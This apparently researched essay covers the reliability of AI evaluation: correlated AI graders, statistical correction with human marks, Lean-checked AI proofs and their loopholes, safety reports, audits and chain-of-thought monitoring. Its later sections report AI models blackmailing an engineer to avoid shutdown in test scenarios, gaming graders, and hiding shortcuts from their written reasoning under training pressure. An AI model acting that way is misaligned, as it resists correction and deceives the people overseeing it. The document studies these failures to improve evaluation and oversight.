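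Shared mistakes also distort rankings. Suppose a grader answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and an evaluator uses its answers as the key. A weaker model gets 70 of those 80 right. It also misses all 20 questions the grader missed, but gives the same wrong answer as the grader on 12 of them. It scores 70 + 12 = 82%. A perfect model scores only 80%, because the key is wrong on the other 20 questions.

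Kim and colleagues saw this pattern in real data, where graders overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company, and underrated stronger ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the ranking can even come out exactly backwards. This happens with yes-or-no questions if every model under test correctly answers all the questions that the grader answers correctly.

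Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel adds. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people for each pair. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

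where k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, nine graders are worth nine votes, and if φ is 1 they are worth one. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, which gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, adding more graders could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. The four models that approved the microscopy questions would count as about 1.8 votes.

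All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 29 of those (9%). Independent graders of the same accuracy would have been wrong in about one in 10,000 such cases. Overall, the panel was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). On a second set of sentences, the best model was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%, but an evaluator would need the human answers to identify that model.

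Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. That probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was also worth about two independent votes on a different task, which was to choose the better of two responses. Methods that weight the graders by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent graders.

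### Correcting a grader with a few human marks

An evaluator can also accept that a grader is biased and measure the bias. Prediction-powered inference, which some drug trials use to correct predicted outcomes, does this by having people mark a small random sample of the items that the grader has marked:

corrected score = grader's mean on many items + mean of (human mark − grader's mark) on the checked items

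Suppose the grader passes 82% of a model's answers to 10,000 questions. People mark 200 answers to other questions drawn at random from the same source. The grader passed 80% of these and the people passed 70%, so the grader was too generous by 10 points. The corrected score is

82% + (70% − 80%) = 72%

The evaluator could have used the human marks alone and reported 70%, but with a wider margin of error. If the grader passed 22 answers that people failed, and failed two that people passed, the 95% margin would be about 6.4 points for the human marks alone and 4.7 points for the corrected score.

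The correction applies a form of outcome-only evaluation to the grader. It doesn't require knowing how the grader was trained or how it reasons, and a poor grader leads to a wide margin of error instead of a wrong answer. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the correction to search results, where people label individual documents but the evaluator wants a score for each query.

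But the evaluator does need to know how the 200 items were chosen, because a developer could hide the grader's bias by picking items it graded correctly. The sample also has to come from the same kind of material as the rest. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that AI graders do worse on students' real mathematical reasoning than on machine-written answers, so a correction measured on one would be wrong for the other.

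Human grades also contain errors, as METR's study of maintainers showed. The method corrects only the grades, so it can't fix problems with the questions. In Gill's experiment, people had confirmed the answers to the generated questions, but the models still scored higher on them than on the questions written by humans.

### How much human work a grader saves

The saving depends on how closely the grader's marks follow the human ones. To get the most from the grader, the evaluator gives its marks a weight, w:

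corrected score = human mean on the checked items + w × (grader's mean on many items − grader's mean on the checked items)

With w = 1, this is the earlier formula. A grader whose marks are mostly noise should get a weight near zero, which leaves just the human marks.

If the evaluator can have unlimited items graded, the grader's overall mean has no sampling error. With the best weight, the variance then falls to 1 − r² of its original value, as it did when a model predicted patients' outcomes in a drug trial. Here r is the correlation between the human marks and the grader's. Sampling variance falls in proportion to the number of items, so the gain in effective sample size is

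1 / (1 − r²)

At r = 0.7, roughly the correlation in the example, the gain is 1/(1 − 0.49), or about 1.96. The 200 human marks are then as informative as 392 without a grader. That assumes an unlimited number of graded items, but with 10,000 the equivalent is still about 385, so grading another million would add almost nothing. A correlation of 0.9 would raise the gain to 5.3.

Dorner and colleagues prove that the gain is at most a factor of two when answers are either right or wrong and the grader passes or fails them. Their theorem assumes that the grader's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are. Under that assumption r² can't exceed 0.5, so the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. They also prove that no other unbiased method could gain more from the same random samples of marks.

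High accuracy isn't enough. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. The grader is also 90% accurate, so it makes 100 marking errors. The table shows three ways those errors could be distributed.

| Wrong answers the grader catches | Right answers it fails | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.80 |

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a grader that passes every answer is 90% accurate but catches no wrong answers. A grader with the same accuracy that catches every wrong answer also fails an equal number of right ones, so half of its failing marks are mistakes. As the model improves, it gives fewer wrong answers, so the grader's own errors can more easily outnumber them.

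The assumption usually holds for the evaluations that matter most to a leading developer, because a company testing its strongest model may have no better model to grade it with. In that case, an AI grader can at best halve the number of human marks needed for a given precision, for example from 1,000 to 500. In experiments on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies, the possible reduction was often much less than twofold. It was more than twofold only when leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models an evaluator uses.

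### When the grader is more accurate than the model

The limit rises when the grader makes fewer mistakes than the model it grades. Dorner and colleagues show that if the grader makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the gain can be at most 2/ε. A grader with half as many mistakes could make each human mark worth up to four, and one with a tenth as many could make it worth up to 20. The real gain can be much lower. In the example with 200 checked answers, the model was wrong on 60 and the grader on 24, so ε is 0.4 and the limit is five, but the correlation between the marks allows a gain of only about two.

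One way to make grading more accurate is to have a strong model grade a weaker one. This won't help measure the best models, but many companies want to know whether a cheaper model is good enough for a particular job, and a strong grader could save them a lot of human marking.

Grading can also be much easier than answering. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, takes far less skill than solving one. Grading is also easier when people have already confirmed the answer key, because the grader only has to decide whether two answers match. People still have to check the keys instead of marking answers, but this is worthwhile if the evaluator will test many models on the same questions, since they check each key only once. With prediction-powered inference, by contrast, people need to mark a new sample for each model, because a grader's bias can differ between models.

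## Proofs checked by computer

AI graders misjudge some answers, and software tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to include. A proof assistant, a program that checks a mathematical proof step by step, avoids both problems. When it accepts a proof about all whole numbers, the result holds for every one. In 2026 AI companies and mathematicians used a proof assistant called Lean to check AI-written solutions to some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

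### How Lean checks a proof

A user gives Lean a statement and a proof, both in Lean's formal language. This short example says that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, which assumes that h is a proof of "P and Q". The proof after it is a piece of data, a pair made from the second and first parts of h. A small program called the kernel checks that h.2 proves Q and that h.1 proves P, so the pair proves "Q and P". The kernel would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, which has a proof of P where the statement needs a proof of Q.

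The kernel receives the same characters and gives the same verdict whether this proof came from a logician, a language model on its thousandth try, or a program that strings symbols together at random. It also has to reject bad proofs without relying on the rest of Lean. People usually write short commands that Lean's front end expands into a full proof, and Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the front end is untrusted by design.

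This makes selective reporting harmless. A worthless drug may pass one of twenty tests by luck, but a false statement has no valid proof, so a kernel that works correctly will reject every attempt to prove it, no matter how many are made. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account of a search in which AI agents reached a proof after about 88 hours. Readers can accept the theorem without reading what the agents tried along the way.

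The kernel applies fixed rules, so it doesn't share the biases of the model that wrote the proof. But the same model may also have written the formal statement, and a misunderstanding of the theorem can go unnoticed there. An expert therefore has to judge whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. This judgment serves as the reference measurement for a formal proof, since a theorem needs no measurement of the physical world.

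### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

The Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a theorem can be misstated. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

Someone would probably notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof that establishes less than readers think. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. The Xena Project reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves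 only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

Reading the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. The author considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable up to a point, because a wrongly defined group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. But a definition that was too loose could make the theorem easier to prove.

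People can guard against this by agreeing on a formal statement before anyone has a proof, much as researchers register a trial's main outcome in advance. Google DeepMind keeps a public collection of formal statements of open problems, and a tool called comparator can check that a submitted proof establishes exactly the agreed statement. Authors can also build their statements from definitions in Mathlib, a large library that human experts check. But Mathlib doesn't yet cover everything, and a proposed statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond what the library contains.

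### Added axioms and faulty checkers

An author can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. If the axiom is the theorem itself, the proof becomes trivial. Lean can list the axioms that any theorem depends on, but someone has to ask for the list and read it.

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny demonstrates several such tricks with tiny files that Lean builds successfully. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in another, 1 counts as a prime number.

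| Trick | Files | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading definitions or types | 3 | Only reading the statement and its definitions |
| An added axiom or a placeholder for a missing proof | 2 | The list of axioms |
| Code that bypasses the kernel | 1 | Running the proof through a kernel again |

The kernel can have faults too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. Kumar's proof was invalid but passed because the kernel was missing a check. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of the report.

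The false proof also passed nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently. Nanoda did make the check that the kernel lacked, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated fault, which the proof also exploited. Two checkers with different faults protect well against accidental errors, but less well against a search for a proof that gets past both. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's fault.

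In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble. Paulson, who created a different proof assistant, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search for further faults in Lean's kernel, and the second checker nanoda caught every fault the system found.

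These faults qualify the claim that repeated attempts do no harm. If one attempt in a million happens to exploit a fault, a million independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one false proof. The danger seems remote so far. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (December 2026) reported never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

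Breitner, who works on Lean, had by October supervised the AI model Claude in writing a checker called con-leche and proving that its method can't accept a contradiction. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's official kernel checked this proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Faults could also remain in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Lean therefore includes a translation of con-leche into another programming language, and a single command rechecks a proof with both versions and several other kernels. It hardly matters that an AI system wrote con-leche, because the proof about it can be judged like any other.

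A more practical limit is the size of the proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project's author to look at it, the author's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores. De Moura says the present method for rechecking proofs with outside kernels does not scale to projects of this size.

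### What people had to examine in the 2026 proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), along with a Lean version that took another 17 hours to produce.

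OpenAI's fluid is subject to a smooth outside force, and someone had to read the official problem to know that it allows this. De Domenico (2026), in *No, AI hasn’t officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet*, notes that OpenAI addressed cases C and D of the official problem, which ask for a breakdown and permit such a force.

The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but OpenAI's written paper could still contain mistakes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this with a simple example in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 this product is −1 and the original expression is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the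 result.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. For example, the written proof needs four extra derivatives of one quantity to control another, while the Lean version needs five, so the paper's intermediate result is stronger than the one proved in Lean. They don't say the paper is wrong, and the mismatch casts no doubt on the theorem. But a mathematician who wants to reuse that step from the paper would have to check it separately.

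A Lean check can't establish who deserves credit either, because credit, unlike correctness, depends on where the proof came from. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year with help from AI tools, including OpenAI's. According to Willison, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on their drafts. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, and Buckmaster got no answer to a second question about training. OpenAI denies having seen their work.

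In October OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and proving that it exists is half of another Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI gave its material to a committee of five experts. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written proof ran to 1,147 pages. The committee started instead with the Lean version and compared its definitions with the standard ones.

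In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid. The hard question for them was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as its test was at first slightly too weak to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Rechecking the original file with any number of kernels would not have exposed the gap, because its proof could still be valid. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

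On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge published a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Both proofs have Lean versions. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) sorted the new results by how well people had "digested" them. The Euler proof was readable, while the Navier–Stokes proof had a broadly clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up. Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim related to prime numbers, existed only as an enormous Lean file, and mathematicians still had to work out its strategy.

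The Navier–Stokes strategy starts with a numerical approximation, much like a simulation, and then proves that an exact solution lies nearby. Similarly, the square of 1.414 is below 2 and the square of 1.415 is above it, so an exact square root of 2 must lie between 1.414 and 1.415. A theorem therefore limits how far the approximation can be from the exact solution, whereas patients were needed to show how far the simulated breast-imaging trial's results were from reality.

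### Solving a problem without understanding it

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected on 11 September 2026 to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

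When people had to find every proof themselves, a solution to a famous problem was good evidence that someone had a new idea, which others could then simplify, teach and use elsewhere. The objection is that a machine-generated proof can be just as correct without anyone having understood it. Similarly, the copied bug fix in a coding benchmark worked but was no longer evidence of the agent's ability.

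Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that the Navier–Stokes problem had little direct practical importance, since engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their computer models of fluids work. Its value lay largely in the methods people might develop while solving it, and he feared that an AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further advances. A few days later, Buckmaster and Alpöge released earlier results on forced fluids, already checked in Lean. Tao learned some of the key ideas from Buckmaster over the phone (Tao, 2026).

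Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. The original classification of finite simple groups filled thousands of pages, more than any one person could fully absorb, and groups of mathematicians can interpret AI proofs too. This is a fair answer to the claim that machine proofs can't lead to understanding, but it is less convincing on whether enough people will interpret them. The medallists worry that rushed announcements leave no time for that work, and that ideas nobody develops will never become part of mathematics.

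### Asking authors to explain their results

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to make authors show that they understand their work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI makes it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them, and that their authors may be unable to answer basic questions. For 2027, STOC limits each author to five submissions, names the authors and makes the papers public.

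Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible human author explains the problem, the main ideas and the technical difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The video can't supply a missing proof or correct an error, so it adds nothing to the formal case for the theorem.

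A video of the author explaining the proof gives the committee some evidence about the author that a correctness check can't. An author who understands a proof can say why it works, which step was hard and how it differs from earlier attempts. The evidence is fairly weak, because an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote, and reviewers can't ask follow-up questions. They also don't have to watch the video. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, so watching each video once would take roughly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. A short live interview would be harder to fake but would take more of the committee's time.

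Understanding also helps people check that a proof establishes the claimed result. The members of the Yang–Mills committee knew what a Yang–Mills theory has to be, so they could see that OpenAI's formal theorem was too weak. If mathematicians stop acquiring such knowledge, Lean will still reject invalid proofs, but fewer people will be able to tell whether a valid proof establishes the right result.

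## Safety claims by AI developers and the records behind them

An accurate safety test, like a valid formal proof, can establish less than its readers think. When an AI company releases a powerful model, it usually publishes a report arguing that the model is safe enough to use. No program can check that argument the way Lean checks a proof. Readers have to judge whether the test results support the conclusion, and that can depend on how the company trained the model as well as how it ran the tests.

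### What a safety report contains

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is a recent example. It assesses whether the model could help people make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate others, and whether people could lose control of the model itself. It combines several kinds of evidence:

| Part of the report | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous abilities, and attempts to defeat the safeguards | Test results |
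| Testing by outside organisations | Test results from someone other than the developer |
| Elicitation, meaning efforts to draw out the model's full ability | An account of how the tests were run |
| Checks for whether the model recognised a test or underperformed on purpose | Evidence about whether to trust the test results |
| Model training | The developer's description of how it made the model |
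| Monitoring after launch | The developer's description of its procedures |

The assessment of misuse takes up 34 pages, while the description of the training takes up about one. A description is also only the company's summary of its records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings.

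### From a test score to a safety claim

A safety case states the reasoning that readers of a list of results would have to supply themselves. Engineers have long used safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case: a claim that is either true or false, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

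Suppose a developer claims that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack. The evidence is that the model failed all 50 practice attacks in a test. The argument is that the practice attacks are easier than a real one, so a model that fails them all would fail at a real one too. This argument relies on several assumptions, and each needs support of its own:

| Assumption | What could support it |
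|---|---|
| The practice attacks are easier than real ones | The judgment of security experts |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | A record of the prompts, tools and number of attempts |
| The developer reported every test | A log of all test runs |
| The developer did not train the model to refuse these particular tasks | Training records |
| Users will get the version that the developer tested | Records of what the company deployed |

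The score of 0 out of 50 would look the same if any of these assumptions were false. A safety case shows critics which assumptions to check, but it doesn't make those assumptions true.

Such arguments are harder to complete for AI models. Lee and colleagues explain that engineers traditionally designed a system to a precise specification and then showed that it met the specification, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. Often there is also no correct answer to test against, so a developer argues that the model is no worse than some existing system, which may never have had a safety check itself. The claim can also be very broad. The top-level claim in the framework that Kapusta and colleagues wrote for the US Defense Department covers a system's whole life, including changes after release.

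The fourth assumption in the table complicates the distinction between how a developer made a product and how it made the evidence. An evaluator could normally ignore training because it is part of making the product. But if the developer trained the model on cases like those in the test, the training also affects what the test result means.

### Training on cases like the test

Anthropic measured this effect on its own models. In earlier research, the company had placed AI models in fictional dilemmas and found that some behaved very badly. For example, a model about to be shut down might blackmail the engineer responsible. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4 and measured the results on three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

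The researchers tried to reduce the bad behaviour by training the model on similar situations. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI system has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the system did not act unethically and trained the model on those. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then improved the answers by adding instructions, during generation, that encouraged the model to think about ethics and openness. They removed those instructions before training. The resulting answers explained why the AI system should resist, and training on them worked much better. In a further dataset, a user faced the dilemma instead of the AI system, and the model gave advice.

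| Training data | Size in tokens | Bad behaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with the AI system resisting | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better-reasoned answers | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows would look the same in a safety report, but Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of bad behaviour and did not resemble the training scenarios. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in that audit. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour, although its training set was only a twenty-eighth the size of the one used for the model in the row above.

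The tests were useful at first because the blackmail scenario represented a much larger class of temptations that nobody could list completely. Once a model has been trained on thousands of similar scenarios, a low score shows that it resists temptations of that kind but is little evidence of how it handles the rest. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

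Released models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on those scenarios. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because the two models differ in other ways. The audit also covers a finite set of situations, and Anthropic says that even a score of 0% on its tests does not guarantee safety.

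An evaluator who had only the test scores could still detect the problem with a new test, if it were a different kind of test from the published ones. A developer that trains on thousands of variations of a blackmail scenario has probably covered the next variation too. Without a different kind of test, the evaluator would need to know what was in the training data.

### What an outside auditor could see

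Most outside evaluators can't inspect training data. Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this makes their conclusions unreliable. An auditor with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and may never find an input that triggers a fault. An auditor with the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can search for such inputs much more efficiently and can briefly retrain the model to find out whether a dangerous ability is absent or merely suppressed. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see the training data, the code and the developer's internal test results.

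Brundage and colleagues, who include Casper, turned this demand into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Estimated cost | What can still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of the model through its interface, its written reasoning, a few internal documents, and the company's statements about training | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
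| 2. Moderate | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and test logs, part of the training data, the safety case, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | All models and training data, detailed accounts of computer use, and major decisions as the company makes them | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
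| 4. Very high | Everything above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of cheating that nobody has foreseen |

A level 1 audit typically lasts a few weeks, and the auditor largely takes the company's word about training. But the auditor can run private tests, which might have shown that Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate did not extend to other situations. At level 2, the auditor can look for the cause in the training data and rerun some of the company's tests. Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose companies that report only their favourable results.

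A small sample of training transcripts can miss rare cases, but a larger one is likely to catch them. If one transcript in 1,000 closely resembles a published test, a random sample of 5,000 has less than a 1% chance of missing them all. The auditor would have to draw the sample, because a company that chose it could leave those transcripts out.

An accurate audit of one model can also mislead people about the company, which may run a riskier model internally or loosen a filter the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover whole companies, and want an audit's conclusions to expire when the systems change.

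Developers have so far granted outsiders limited access on privately negotiated terms. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the highest level reached in existing practice, with a few early pilots completed. They found that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that used confidential information. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes outside testing for each of the three kinds of misuse it covers. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a secure computing system that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only with small models not in commercial use.

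Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all leading developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 perhaps by early and late 2027, if investment began quickly. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits. Developers have legitimate reasons to hesitate, since an auditor with the weights or training data could leak trade secrets or make theft easier. A cost of $1 million is unlikely to deter a leading developer but could seriously burden a small one.

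### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Even a level 1 auditor can read this record of how the model reached its result. How far the auditor can trust it depends on what the developer rewarded during training.

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compares two kinds of feedback for training language models on school mathematics problems, one based on whether the final answer is right and the other on whether each step is right. A wrong method can still produce a right answer, as when a pupil finds the area of a 2-by-2 square by adding 2 and 2.

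Feedback on final answers alone produced answers about as accurate as feedback on reasoning steps, and required less work from human markers. But models reasoned correctly only with feedback on steps, or with feedback from a second model that had learned to judge steps much as a human marker would. The best methods in the study reduced the share of wrong answers from 16.8% in the previous best system to 12.7%. Among solutions with a right answer, they reduced the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0%, or about one in seven, to 3.4%.

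Later work found that feedback on steps could improve the answers too. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps in harder problems and used them to train a model that picked the best of many attempted solutions. This model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a model trained on final answers. But in 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had trained a strong reasoning model mainly by rewarding correct final answers. It had also tried using a model to grade the steps, but the model in training learned to game the grader.

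A step in a mathematical solution contains everything a marker needs to judge it. If the algebra is valid, it doesn't matter whether the model wrote it to please the marker, just as Lean checks a proof the same way whatever the reason it was written. But when an auditor uses written reasoning to learn what a model did elsewhere, such as whether it took a shortcut in its code, the reasoning can look fine even if the code is not.

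### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

In October 2026, Google published figures on what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its reasoning. The penalty was meant to stop the model from gaming its tasks, but the model could also reduce it by no longer writing about its shortcuts.

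*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety report on a small training run that Google analysed, which did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty could no longer act on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's explanation, although it is only one comparison between small runs.

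If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a modest improvement.

The damage to the record as evidence is larger than that. Suppose the model takes a shortcut in 20 of every 100 tasks at the start and in about 25 at the end, and never reports one it didn't take. An auditor counts a task as clean if the model's reasoning mentions no shortcut.

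| | Tasks that look clean | Share of those that contain a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 82 of 100 | 3% |
| End of training | 84 of 100 | 11% |
| If the model never mentioned a shortcut | 100 of 100 | 25% |

In the last row, the auditor learns nothing from reading the reasoning, because every task looks clean whether or not the model took a shortcut. A clean record is informative only if a shortcut would probably have left a trace. Rewarding clean records removes these traces, and does so fastest when removing them is easier than changing the behaviour.

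An earlier OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, had found the same effect. According to the summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more accurately than watching its actions alone, but direct pressure on the reasoning can quickly lead the model to hide its intentions and keep misbehaving. Google cites its own accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

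*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar mistakes at Anthropic. The post warns that people might miss ways current models game their training, or wrongly conclude that bad behaviour was unintentional. It adds that Anthropic relied little on models' written reasoning for the claims in its risk report, so the accidents weakened those claims less than they would have weakened a safety case built on that reasoning.

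Google could detect the change because it also examined the solutions, which showed signs of shortcuts regardless of what the reasoning contained. An auditor who has only the reasoning would need the training records to find out whether any reward or penalty had affected it. Auditors can sample those records at level 2 but not at level 1. One model's records may not be enough, because developers sometimes use an older model's reasoning to start training a new one. The post about Anthropic warns that the new model could partly inherit the older one's tendency to leave things out.
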